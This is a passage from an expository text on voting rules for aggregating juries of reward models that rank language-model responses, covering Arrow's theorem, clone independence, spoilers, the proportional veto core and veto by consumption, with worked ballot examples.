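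Borda never elects a Condorcet loser. Such a response gets less than half the votes in each of its contests, so its total is below the average of all the responses and can't be the highest. Borda fails the majority property in the earlier example with colours, where three of five people rank blue first but red wins. Instant runoff also never elects a Condorcet loser if the program removes one response at a time, because the winner must beat the last remaining rival head to head. In the necklace example, the version that removes all tied responses at once elects reply A, which loses to both other replies.

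Minimax can also elect the same response after every juror's ballot is reversed, a failure that Schulze credits the mathematician Donald Saari with pointing out. In the earlier example with 15 jurors, minimax elects D. The nine jurors who ranked D last rank it first on the reversed ballots, so D wins again.

The table doesn't show how often a rule fails. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) object that such guarantees usually concern the worst case and ignore how real data are distributed, so relying on them can rule out methods that would do well in practice. Holliday and Pacuit reply that nobody knows the true distribution of profiles, and that improbable failures happen. The distribution is even less certain for juries of reward models than for elections, because there are so few data.

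### Arrow's theorem

No rule in the table satisfies IIA, and Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 explains why. Suppose there are at least three responses and a finite jury, and a function turns every possible profile into a collective ranking that is complete and transitive. (Complete means that it compares every pair, and transitive means that it contains no cycles.) Suppose also that the function satisfies two conditions:

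1. If every juror ranks $a$ above $b$, the collective ranking does too.
2. The collective order of $a$ and $b$ depends only on how each juror orders $a$ and $b$.

Then the function is a dictatorship. There is one juror such that whenever this juror prefers $a$ to $b$, the collective ranking puts $a$ above $b$, whatever the other ballots contain.

A jury needs only a winner, not a full ranking, so the theorem in this form doesn't apply to it directly, but Conitzer and colleagues note that a similar theorem holds for functions that return just a winner. A rule that always returns one winner also can't combine unanimity, IIA and the majority property, as a small example shows. Suppose three jurors rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, and the rule picks A. Every juror then moves B to the bottom, which gives A, C, B once and C, A, B twice. Nobody has changed the order of A and C,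 so by IIA C can't win. Everyone ranks A above B, so by unanimity B can't win either. The rule must therefore pick A, which violates the majority property because two of the three jurors rank C first. Starting with B or C as the winner leads to the same problem.

Conitzer and colleagues conclude that IIA is the condition to relax, which lets preferences about other responses affect the choice between $a$ and $b$. All seven rules violate IIA, and none is a dictatorship. Irrelevant responses don't affect every vote, though. If a slate has a Condorcet winner, Copeland, minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze all keep electing it however many losing responses the operator removes.

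Arrow's theorem covers only functions that use rankings. The sum of the jurors' raw scores satisfies a version of IIA, because whether $a$ has a higher total than $b$ depends only on the scores given to $a$ and $b$. The difficulty with summing is that the jurors' scores have no common scale.

The theorem also requires the function to handle every possible profile, and some juries can't produce every profile. Suppose the jurors use only two basis functions, with non-negative weights that add up to one, as in the design by Bose and colleagues. A single number $w$ between 0 and 1 then describes each juror, and each response's score is a straight line in $w$. Two straight lines cross at most once, so the jurors who prefer $a$ to $b$ all lie on one side of some value of $w$. With an odd number of jurors, the majority in every contest agrees with the juror whose $w$ is in the middle, so there can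 be no majority cycle. Cycles become possible with a third basis function. For example, one occurs if the three functions rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, and each of three jurors puts all its weight on a different function.

### When more support makes a response lose

Instant runoff is the only rule of the seven that fails monotonicity. Suppose that 17 jurors vote on three responses:

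| Number of jurors | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | C | B | B |
| Second | B | A | C | A |
| Third | C | B | A | C |

A and B have six first-place votes each and C has five, so the rule removes C. C's five votes go to A, which beats B by 11 to 6.

If the last two jurors move A to the top, their ballots become A, B, C. A then has eight first places, C has five and B has four, so the rule removes B instead of C. The four jurors who still rank B first have C second, so their votes go to C, which beats A by 9 to 8. Moving A up on two ballots has made it lose to C, which those two jurors ranked last both before and after the change.

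The extra support changes which opponent A meets in the final round. A beats B easily but narrowly loses to C. On both sets of ballots, Borda, minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze elect A, while Copeland has a three-way tie. Moving a response up can only add to its Borda points and improve its head-to-head results, so this paradox can't arise under Borda, Copeland or minimax. Holliday and Pacuit state that ranked pairs and Schulze are also monotonic, though the proofs are longer.

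Jurors' ballots can change like this whenever the operator refits the jurors. Suppose the two jurors' owners answer ten more comparisons and the new weights put A ahead of B. The system's answer then changes from A to C, and someone who sees only the answers might conclude that the new data favoured C. Under instant runoff, a change of winner is therefore poor evidence of which way the jurors' preferences have moved.

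A monotonic rule only partly solves this problem. Monotonicity applies when one response moves up and the others stay in the same order, but a new weight on conciseness, for instance, changes the scores of every response on the slate. The condition fits better when a developer edits one response, because the scores of the others stay the same. A developer who keeps revising a response to please more jurors has good reason to avoid instant runoff.

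Adding jurors can also make instant runoff choose the response that those jurors rank last. Suppose that in a jury of nine, two rank the responses A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and four rank them C, A, B. Instant runoff removes A, and B beats C by 5 to 4. If two more jurors join who rank them A, B, C, the rule removes B instead, and C beats A by 7 to 4. Borda can't fail in this way, because a new ballot always gives more points to the higher of any two responses. But Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with at least four candidates and enough voters, every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner fails participation for some set of ballots, meaning that some voters would get a result they prefer by not voting. In public elections, this gives those voters a reason to stay at home. Jurors don't decide whether to vote, but the people they represent may decide whether to supply the data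 for a juror.

### One more losing response

A slate is only a sample of what the language model could write, so one extra draw can add a response that nobody would miss. Holliday and Pacuit give an example that simplifies the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. With 100 jurors in place of the voters, 66 prefer response D to response P and 34 prefer P to D, so D wins under any of the seven rules. Then the model draws a third response, R:

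| Number of jurors | 37 | 29 | 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | R | D | P |
| Second | D | P | D |
| Third | P | R | R |

R loses to each of the others by 63 to 37, but it takes 37 first places from D. D now has the fewest first places, so instant runoff removes it and elects P. The four head-to-head rules still elect D, the Condorcet winner.

Those four rules can also change their winner when a losing response joins. In the earlier 23-juror profile, A beats B by 12 to 11 when they are the only responses. When C joins, minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze all elect B. Holliday and Pacuit argue that some such changes are reasonable. They call a newcomer a spoiler only if it turns a winner into a loser without winning itself, and more voters prefer the old winner to the newcomer than the reverse. R is therefore a spoiler for D, but C is not a spoiler for A, because 15 of the 23 jurors prefer C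 to A, which is a new and stronger objection to A.

Minimax never allows a spoiler in this sense, because a new response that loses to the old winner can't worsen that winner's worst defeat or lessen any other response's. Ranked pairs and Schulze sometimes allow one. Holliday and Pacuit therefore propose Split Cycle, which discards the narrowest victory in every majority cycle and elects every response that is then undefeated. It prevents spoilers and never elects a Condorcet loser, but it returns several winners more often than Schulze does. In their simulations with seven candidates, more than half of the profiles where Schulze returned fewer winners than Split Cycle were ones where adding some candidate had knocked out a Schulze winner that beat the added candidate head to head, so Schulze is more decisive partly because it allows spoilers.

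The four head-to-head rules agree whenever there is a Condorcet winner, so how much these differences matter depends on how often cycles occur. Schulze compared three of the rules on a million computer-generated test cases for each number of alternatives. With ten alternatives, his rule agreed with minimax in 92% of cases but with ranked pairs in only 58%, so at least four in ten of these cases had no unique Condorcet winner. Cycles are rare in real elections, so the rules would probably disagree less often on a real jury's votes.

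### Why a single reward model can break unanimity

All seven rules respect unanimity, but a pooled reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can violate it. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, in a setting they call linear social choice. Each annotator's ranking comes from some set of weights, and the collective ranking must come from a set of weights too.

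Ge and colleagues proved that fitting the weights with any of the usual convex penalties, including the Bradley-Terry one, fails two properties on some populations. The first, unanimity for rankings, requires the collective ranking to put $a$ above $b$ if everyone prefers $a$ to $b$. The second, pairwise majority consistency, applies when one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and some set of weights can produce it. The method must then return that ranking.

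The proof uses three responses and a near-copy of each. In the instance below, two thirds of the annotators have weights of 1 and 3 on the two features, and one third have weights of -1 and 0. Every annotator compares every pair of responses.

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Pooled reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | -2 | 0.93 |
| A′ | 1.9 | 1 | 4.9 | -1.9 | 0.89 |
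| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | -1 | 0.51 |
| B′ | 0.9 | 1 | 3.9 | -0.9 | 0.47 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | -0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | -0.04 |

Both groups prefer C′ to C, but the pooled model ranks C higher. The best Bradley-Terry fit has weights of about 0.42 and 0.09, and ranking C′ above C would require the second weight to be more than twice the first. With such weights, the model would predict a much larger majority for B over C than for A over B, whereas two thirds of the annotators prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C. Matching those majorities approximately reduces the training loss more than ordering C and C′ correctly. The fit also fails the second property, because the majority ranks C′ above C and some set of weights can produce the majority's ranking.

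Best-of-N would still return A from this slate. But if the language model drew only C and C′, best-of-N would return the one that everybody likes less. The theorem proves that such populations exist but gives no estimate of how common they are, and Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that unanimity also fails for richer types of reward model.

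Training on majority labels restores pairwise majority consistency but not unanimity. Ge and colleagues proved that every linear method that uses only the direction of each majority violates unanimity in some cases, because a majority label doesn't distinguish a vote of 51% from a vote of 100%. They designed leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality to fix this. It considers only the rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. From these it gives first place to the response with the highest possible Copeland score, then fills each later place in the same way. The method satisfies both properties and is monotonic for the response in first place. It requires solving small optimisation problems, about as many as the square of the number of responses.

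A direct vote on the slate avoids the problem. Each juror keeps its own weights, and the voting rule works on finished ballots. The rule returns one of the responses, so the result doesn't have to fit a single set of weights. In the example, every juror ranks C′ above C, so none of the seven rules can elect C. Ge and colleagues mention that one could fit weights to each person and then vote on the resulting rankings, which earlier projects had done.

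This guarantee applies to the jurors' preferences, which may all differ from those of the people they represent. If the shared basis functions don't capture what makes one response better, every juror may rank it too low, and the rule must then follow their unanimous but mistaken preference.

### Majorities or compromises

Among the rules that avoid the worst failures, the main choice is between those that follow head-to-head majorities and those that favour broadly acceptable responses, such as Borda. Theorists have argued about this since the eighteenth century, when the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the two approaches. Suppose that 31 jurors vote on four responses:

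| Number of jurors | 16 | 15 |
|---|---|---|
| First | A | B |
| Second | C | C |
| Third | D | D |
| Fourth | B | A |

A is the Condorcet winner, since it beats each of the others by 16 to 15. Borda gives A 48 points, B 45, C 62 and D 31, so C wins.

The case for A is that any other choice goes against a majority. If the system returns C, 16 of the 31 jurors would have preferred A. Schulze similarly argues that a good rule should overrule as few voters as possible. A also wins regardless of which losing responses are on the slate, whereas C wins under Borda only because D is included. Without D, the Borda totals would be 32 for A, 31 for C and 30 for B, so A would win. D changes the winner to C even though every juror considers D worse than C, just as green made red win in the example with colours.

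Supporters of Borda reply that choosing A ignores the other 15 jurors, who rank it last, whereas nobody ranks C lower than second. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as rewarding broad acceptability instead of victory in particular contests. When people's values conflict, as on the women's rights question in Freedman's experiment, an operator may well prefer a response that both sides can accept. Borda is an imprecise way to find one, because a ballot doesn't show whether C is a close second or a distant one. A later section covers whether a minority should have stronger protection, such as a veto.

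The usual criticism of compromise, which Halpern and colleagues report, is that a bland response everyone moderately approves of can beat a distinctive one that some people love and others dislike. This is a serious concern for a chatbot, because an answer of "it depends" may be inoffensive without helping anyone. Majority rules offer only limited protection, because a bland response can also be the Condorcet winner. If 10 of the 31 jurors ranked one bold answer first, 10 ranked another first, both groups ranked a bland answer second, and the other 11 jurors ranked it first, the bland answer would beat each bold one by 21 votes to 10.

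Juror errors strengthen the case for Borda in this example. A leads B by a single vote, and a fitted juror may rank the two in the wrong order. Even if each juror has only a 2% chance of that mistake, independently of the others, there is about a one in five chance that B comes out ahead of A. If one of the 16 jurors had the other group's ballot, B would be the Condorcet winner, and the system would switch from one side's favourite to the other's. Borda would still elect C, by 14 points. But Borda's result can change with the slate, which the language model draws at random. The same 31 jurors would elect C if D is in the slate, but A if D is left out.

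## Which responses reach the vote and what near-duplicates do

A jury can only elect a response that is on the slate. If the language model has a probability $p$ of writing a certain kind of response on each draw, a slate of $k$ independent draws contains at least one with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose each response drawn from the model has a 2% chance of being an acceptable compromise on a divisive question. A slate of 16 responses will include at least one such compromise 28% of the time, and a slate of 100 will include one 87% of the time. Reaching 95% takes 149 responses, or about 3,000 if the chance per response is 0.1%.

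Recent theory on best-of-N differs on how much it matters whether the slate contains such a response. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that the quality of the selected response depends on the language model's coverage of good responses, which is roughly how much probability it gives them. If coverage is very good, best-of-N can be optimal with the right N. Under more realistic conditions its guarantees are weaker, and a very large N makes the result worse because it creates more chances to select a response that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

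*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* is more favourable to best-of-N because it measures success by win rate (how often the selected response beats a comparison response) instead of expected reward. By this measure, well-tuned best-of-N is optimal under mild conditions. But win rate is a poor measure of whether a slate contains rare responses. Even with a perfect reward model, the best of 16 draws beats a fresh draw from the same language model 16 times out of 17, and the best of 100 beats it 100 times out of 101. The larger slate hardly improves the win rate, although it is three times as likely to contain the compromise. Coverage is therefore the more relevant measure for a jury, and it has to include responses that different groups would favour.

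### Independent draws or a prompt for variety

When a model strongly favours one outlook, drawing more samples adds other outlooks only slowly. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared 21 language models with 15,000 people in five countries on everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help. They used two scales derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from secular to traditional and religious values, and the other from self-expression to "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first. People's preferences varied widely on both scales, but the models' English responses were almost all secular and self-expressive. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, did not reliably widen the models' range.

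Only 15% of slates of four independently drawn responses included one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. When the team then asked each model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. These percentages are approximate, because a language model classified the responses and it had matched 80% to 91% of the labels on a test set.

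The prompt works because the model writes each response with the earlier ones in its context, which makes repetition less likely. Four prompted responses include a traditional response more often than sixteen independent draws would. Sixteen draws are equivalent to four independent slates of four, so they would include one at most $1 - 0.85^4 = 48\%$ of the time on average. For survival values, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 76%, so a larger independent slate might do better than four prompted responses.

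Whoever controls the slate can influence the result. In the previous section's example with 31 jurors, leaving out a losing response changed the Borda winner. When responses are drawn independently, the model's developer has this influence, because training determines which positions the model takes by default. If a prompt asks for variety, whoever writes the prompt has it instead. Freedman asked for responses that vary along moral dimensions she had chosen beforehand. For the questions used to fit her jurors, she also asked for positions that people could plausibly have held between the 16th and 21st centuries. Response 6 on her women's rights slate rejects equal rights, and would probably almost never come up in independent draws from a current chatbot. She lists the slate, the jury and the voting rule among the things an operator can openly adjust.

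A third method, from *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, gives the population more influence over which responses reach the vote. For each response, the software picks a random person's characteristics and asks the model to answer from that person's perspective. If a fifth of the users are poorer students, as in the college assistant example, 97% of slates of sixteen would contain at least one response from such a student's perspective. How well this works depends on how well the model can imitate people.

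The same paper suggests that a model with only pretraining might also be a fairly neutral source, since such models seem more politically moderate than those with further training. This is an argument for the part of Conitzer and colleagues' proposal that later systems dropped.

### How often responses repeat one another

Independent draws also produce many near-duplicates. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They measured similarity by comparing embeddings, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to the same prompt was above 0.8.

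Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same prompt will always look alike by this measure. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas also exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after this correction.

Their own data show the repetition more directly. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. Among the 617 responses that offered just one metaphor, 85% did. If a single model behaved like this pool, a slate of sixteen would typically contain 13 or 14 river metaphors, and about one slate in 13 would contain only river metaphors. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tested, so slates on other topics would usually be more mixed.

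### Clones under each voting rule

A voting rule uses only the ballots, so similar texts affect the result only through how the jurors rank them. Two responses are clones if every juror ranks them next to each other. For example, two responses that both use a river metaphor are not clones if one is much longer and some jurors rank other responses between them.

A voting rule satisfies independence of clones, a property Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987, if removing one of two clones never changes whether any other response wins, and the remaining clone wins if either clone won before. The property doesn't restrict which of the two clones can win when both are on the slate.

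Plurality fails because clones split their supporters' votes. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48% an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and its supporters divide evenly between them, each floor gets 26% and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%.

Borda fails in the opposite direction, by rewarding a response for having a weaker copy. Suppose that 60 jurors prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, so A wins by 60 points to 40. The language model then draws B′, which every juror ranks just below B:

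| Response | Points from each of the 60 | Points from each of the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 140 |
| B′ | 0 | 1 | 40 |

B now wins by 140 to 120. The copy gives B an extra point from each of the 100 jurors, but gives A an extra point only from the 60 who prefer A. Green helps red in the same way in the earlier example with colours.

More copies make the effect larger. If a slate of sixteen contains A and fifteen versions of B, and all the jurors rank those versions in the same order, A wins only if more than 15/16 of the jurors (about 94%) support it. The effect depends on the jurors agreeing about which version is best. If half of each group in the table preferred B′ to B, the two versions would get 90 points each and A would win with 120. Jurors will often agree, for instance when one version contains a mistake.

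Minimax and Copeland also fail. In the earlier example where minimax elects D, all 15 jurors rank A, B and C together, either above or below D, so the three are clones. If only one of them were in the vote, D would lose. Copeland fails because each clone adds another contest for the other responses to win or lose.

Instant runoff is immune to clones because when one clone is eliminated, its votes pass to the other, which is ranked next on all those ballots. In the restaurant example, eliminating one floor gives the other 52% of the vote. A response that is not a clone can be eliminated before either clone only if it has fewer first places than each of them, in which case it would also have been eliminated if a single clone had held all their votes. The other responses are therefore eliminated in the same order with or without the extra clone.

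Ranked pairs and Schulze are immune because both clones have the same margin against every other response. Under Schulze, any path through one clone has an equally strong path through the other, so adding a clone doesn't change the path strengths between other responses. Under ranked pairs, the clones' victories over another response come up at the same point in the list, and the rule treats them alike. The original version of ranked pairs could fail when margins were equal, so Tideman and Thomas Zavist published a corrected version in 1989.

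Freedman chose instant runoff as her main rule because it is immune to clones. Language models tend to produce clusters of similar responses, which would otherwise divide the votes of like-minded jurors. She used the parallel-universe version of the rule. In the restaurant example, the version that removes all tied options at once would remove both floors and elect the Indian restaurant. But immunity to clones is an equally good reason to choose ranked pairs or Schulze, which, unlike instant runoff, are also monotonic.

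### Similar responses that are not exact clones

The guarantee applies only if every juror ranks the two responses next to each other, and *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* calls it "brittle" for this reason. Pairs that meet this condition, known as exact clones, become rare as juries grow. If each of thirty jurors independently had a 90% chance of ranking two similar responses next to each other, all thirty would do so only 4% of the time.

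Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, studied what happens when a few voters rank another option between the two. He proved that with four or more options, instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze can all fail however small the share of such voters is. His construction for instant runoff gives the following profile for 45 jurors:

| Number of jurors | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
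|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | D | C | A | B |
| Second | B | A | A | D | D | D |
| Third | C | C | B | A | B | A |
| Fourth | D | D | C | B | C | C |

All but four jurors rank A and B next to each other. Instant runoff removes D and then C, and A wins. But if the language model had not drawn B, instant runoff would remove C first, and D would beat A 23 to 22. If the model had not drawn A, D would beat B by the same score.

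Delemazure also studied clones in real votes. One dataset, from the Habermas Machine project, contained 2,581 votes, each with five people ranking four statements. Another covered 1,070 local elections in Scotland, where parties often put up several candidates. Exact clones appeared in 36.5% of the Habermas Machine votes, about twice the rate for random rankings, but in none of the Scottish elections. The table shows the share of pairs for which removing one clone left the result unchanged, apart from the other clone taking its place. Two options are near-clones if at most a fifth of the voters ranked another option between them.

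| Rule | Exact clones, Habermas Machine | Near-clones, Habermas Machine | Near-clones, Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 100% | 85% | 94% |
| Ranked pairs | 100% | 83% | 94% |
| Borda | 91% | 71% | 84% |
| Plurality | 91% | 73% | 84% |

The rules that are immune to exact clones were also more stable with near-clones, by 10 to 14 percentage points. So the guarantee has some practical value even where it doesn't strictly apply. But these votes had far fewer options than a slate of sixteen, and none of the voters was a reward model.

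### Ninety-nine neutral responses and one insult

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* also objects that immunity to clones ignores how often the model writes a response. A language model might write a neutral summary 99% of the time and otherwise insult a minority, so that a slate of 100 responses contains 99 neutral summaries and one insult. If the jurors regard the neutral summaries as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze rule elects the insult, just as it would if the slate held only one neutral summary. The paper argues that the insult's rarity marks it as a fringe position, which the minority should be able to veto.

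The example is a case against majority rule. If the only candidates were one neutral summary and one insult, the insult would win 51 to 49 under all seven rules, and immunity to clones only preserves that result when the model adds 98 copies of the neutral summary. Rules without immunity don't reliably protect the minority either. Plurality splits the neutral vote among the copies, which makes it easier for the insult to win. Borda elects a neutral summary if the jurors broadly agree on which one is best, but elects the insult if their preferences among the 99 are evenly spread.

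Whether a response's frequency should count depends on how the responses were generated. When they are drawn independently from a chatbot, frequency mostly reflects the developer's training. The models that Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested rarely expressed traditional values, although many people preferred responses that did, so treating rare responses as fringe would add to the models' bias. If the software instead writes each response from the perspective of a random member of the population, a rule that ignores frequency discards information about people. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* acknowledges that its approach needs a distribution of responses that the voters find broadly acceptable.

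### Removing duplicates or giving them less weight

An operator can remove duplicates before the vote. Removing identical texts is easy and also prevents ties within a ballot. Removing similar texts requires a test of similarity, and a cut-off on embedding similarity is a poor one. Judging by the figures from Schaeffer and colleagues, a cut-off of 0.8 would merge between a fifth and a third of the pairs that express different ideas.

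Another option is to use a language model to label the main idea of each response, as Schaeffer and colleagues did for the metaphors, and keep one response per idea. But the labels then determine which differences are preserved. If two responses about paying for college get the same label, and only one mentions the Pell Grant, this step could remove the one response that helps the poorer students.

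*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) keeps every response but gives similar ones less weight. The method is for training a pooled reward model, which inherits Borda's weakness. Each response $y$ in the training data gets a weight $w(y)$, the share of the space of all possible responses that lies closer to $y$ than to any other response in the data. In the paper's example, the space is a square with responses at three of its corners, which have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of one of the responses with weight 0.375 gives the pair a combined weight of only 0.42 and barely changes the other weights. Training multiplies the penalty for each comparison by the weights of both responses.

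Procaccia and colleagues proved that adding a near-copy hardly changes the fitted rewards with these weights, whereas it can change them a lot in standard training. They also ran a small test in which GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art in standard training, but the rewards stayed about the same when the weights were used. They caution that one constructed case doesn't show how common the problem is.

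The method does not transfer directly to a jury that votes by Borda. The natural adaptation multiplies each head-to-head count by the weight of the opponent:

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{b \neq a} w(b)\, n(a,b)$$

In the example with 100 jurors, suppose A has a weight of 0.5 and B and B′ have 0.25 each. A then scores $60 \times 0.5 = 30$, but B scores $40 \times 0.5 + 100 \times 0.25 = 45$ and still wins. The proof by Procaccia and colleagues assumes that people choose almost at random between near-identical texts. A ballot, however, turns even a tiny difference in score into a full preference, so B beats B′ by 100 to 0. The operator would also have to leave out contests between near-copies. A would then win by 30 to 20, the same proportion as in the original vote.

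The operator can check for near-duplicates more directly with the ballots than with any measure of textual similarity. For each pair of responses, the operator can count how many jurors rank another response between them, then remove one response from each pair that few jurors separate and repeat the vote. If the winner changes, the result depended on how many similar responses the language model happened to draw, and the operator can draw a new set of responses before answering the user.

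## When a majority outvotes a minority

Suppose ten jurors vote on five answers to a question about paying for college. Answer C leaves out the Pell Grant, the aid programme for poorer students. D mentions it in one sentence, and E, F and G give it more and more space. Six jurors represent better-off students and four represent poorer ones. All ten prefer a short passage about the grant to a long one.

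| Number of jurors | 6 | 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First | C | D |
| Second | D | E |
| Third | E | F |
| Fourth | F | G |
| Fifth | G | C |

Six of the ten jurors rank C first and the other four rank it last, so C beats every other response by 6 to 4. Plurality, instant runoff, Copeland, minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze all elect C. Borda elects D, which no juror ranks lower than second, by 34 points to 24.

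The four jurors can't rely on Borda, though. D gets 30 of its 34 points from being ranked above E, F and G. If the language model had drawn only C and D, C would have won by 6 to 4. Borda often favours compromises, but it doesn't guarantee a group any power to keep out a response that all its members rank last. In 1981 Hervé Moulin proposed a condition that does guarantee such power.

### A veto in proportion to a group's size

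Moulin's idea, as *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) summarises it, is that a given fraction of the voters should be able to veto the same fraction of the candidates. A group $T$ of jurors blocks response $a$ if there is a set $S$ of responses that every member of the group prefers to $a$, and

$$\frac{|S|}{k} > 1 - \frac{|T|}{N}$$

where $k$ is the number of responses and $N$ the number of jurors. The proportional veto core consists of the responses that no group can block. A small group can therefore block a response only if its members prefer nearly everything else on the slate.

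The four jurors are 40% of the jury, so they can block a response only if they prefer more than 60% of the slate to it. They prefer D, E, F and G to C, which is 80% of the slate, so they can block C. The other six would need to prefer more than 40% of the slate to D to block it, but they prefer only C, which is 20%. All ten jurors together can block E, F and G, because everyone prefers D to them. D is therefore the only response in the core.

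Moulin proved that the core always contains at least one response. He also proved that it never contains a response that more than $N/k$ jurors rank last, as *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) recounts. With thirty jurors and sixteen responses, $N/k$ is 1.875, so the core excludes any response that at least two jurors rank last.

Majorities lose power under this condition. With $k$ responses, a group that agrees only on its first choice can guarantee that this choice wins only if it is more than $1 - 1/k$ of the jury, which is 80% with five responses and about 94% with sixteen. A majority that agrees on more of the slate has more control. For example, if six of ten jurors rank the same three of five responses above the other two, one of those three must win.

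The core can also be less sensitive than Borda to which other responses are on the slate. In the earlier example with 31 jurors, who are split between A and B, Borda elected the compromise C only when a worse response, D, was also on the slate. The core contains only C whether or not D is on the slate, because each side can block the other side's favourite.

### Voting by veto

The core may contain several responses, so the operator still needs a rule that picks one of them. Moulin's vote by veto works as follows when there is one more response than there are jurors:

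1. Put the jurors in some order.
2. Let each juror in turn remove the response it ranks lowest among those still on the slate.
3. Return the one response that remains.

The order of the jurors can affect the winner, and the numbers of jurors and responses rarely match so neatly. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) proposed a version called veto by consumption that solves both problems. Every response starts with a weight of 1. All jurors remove weight simultaneously and at the same speed, each from the response it ranks lowest among those left. When a response has no weight left, the jurors that were reducing it move to their lowest-ranked remaining response. The last response to lose all its weight wins.

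In the college example, six jurors start by removing weight from G and four from C. If each juror removes one unit of weight per minute, G disappears at 10 seconds, when C still has a third of its weight. The six then move up to F, and C disappears at 15 seconds, when F has half its weight left. All ten jurors then remove weight from F, which disappears at 18 seconds, and then from E, which disappears at 24, so D wins.

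The winner is always in the core. Suppose a group $T$ could block the winner $a$ because all its members prefer the responses in $S$ to $a$. As long as $a$ has weight left, no member removes anything from $S$, so the group removes weight only from the other $k - |S|$ responses. By the end, each juror has removed $k/N$ units of weight, so the group has removed $k|T|/N$. Because the group can block $a$, this is more than the total weight of the responses outside $S$, which is impossible.

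The procedure treats all jurors alike, respects unanimity, and takes a number of steps proportional to $N \times k$, about the same as Borda.

### From one slate to everything the model could write

The core of a slate says nothing about responses that the language model might have written but didn't. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues address this in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. They replace the share of the slate with a probability. If $\mu(S)$ is the probability that a fresh draw from the model falls in the set $S$, a group $T$ from a population of $n$ people blocks response $a$ at level $\varepsilon$ when all its members prefer everything in $S$ to $a$ and

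$$\mu(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n} + \varepsilon$$

A larger $\varepsilon$ makes blocking harder. A response's critical epsilon is the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which nobody can block it. This measures how far the response is from being common ground, and 0 is the best value. If the model writes the five college responses equally often, the four jurors prefer 80% of the responses to C and need only 60% to block it, so C has a critical epsilon of 0.2. We can also read critical epsilon as the share of the population that would have to leave the blocking group to remove its veto. If two of the four jurors left, the other two would need more than 80% and could no longer block C.

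The allowance $\varepsilon$ is necessary because an unlimited supply of responses may have no best one. If everyone agrees that every possible response has a slightly better alternative, the whole population can block every response at $\varepsilon = 0$. For any $\varepsilon$ above 0, Chooi and colleagues proved that responses nobody can block make up at least a share $\varepsilon$ of what the model writes. So 59 draws have at least a 95% chance of including a response with a critical epsilon of at most 0.05. With the usual sixteen draws, the bound at the same probability is about 0.17.

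Identifying the good draw takes more data. The procedure that Chooi and colleagues analyse draws many responses, then repeatedly picks a random person and removes that person's least favourite of those remaining, until one is left. It needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ responses and vetoes, up to a logarithmic factor, regardless of the size of the population. No method can do much better. The proof uses two responses that each appeal to half the population, where the right choice is the one the model writes slightly more often. Identifying it takes as many draws as detecting a slightly biased coin.

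These guarantees need very large samples. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 10,800 responses, and halving $\varepsilon$ raises this to about 48,000. The formula covers the worst case, however, and the team's experiment suggests that far fewer responses can be enough.

### How common rules did on simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues tested the rules on six American political topics, including abortion, healthcare and the environment. They took 815 artificial adult personas, designed to reflect the United States census, and drew 100 of them at a time. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote one statement from each persona's point of view, then ranked all 100 statements on behalf of each persona. Each rule picked a winner using only 20 of the personas and 20 of the statements. The team then computed that winner's critical epsilon using all 100 personas and all 100 statements,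 and repeated the process 40 times per topic.

They also asked a GPT model to write a compromise itself, giving it varying amounts of information. The table gives the mean critical epsilon across all six topics and for abortion, the topic where the methods differed most.

| Source of the statement | Abortion | All six topics |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0005 |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0026 |
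| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0047 |
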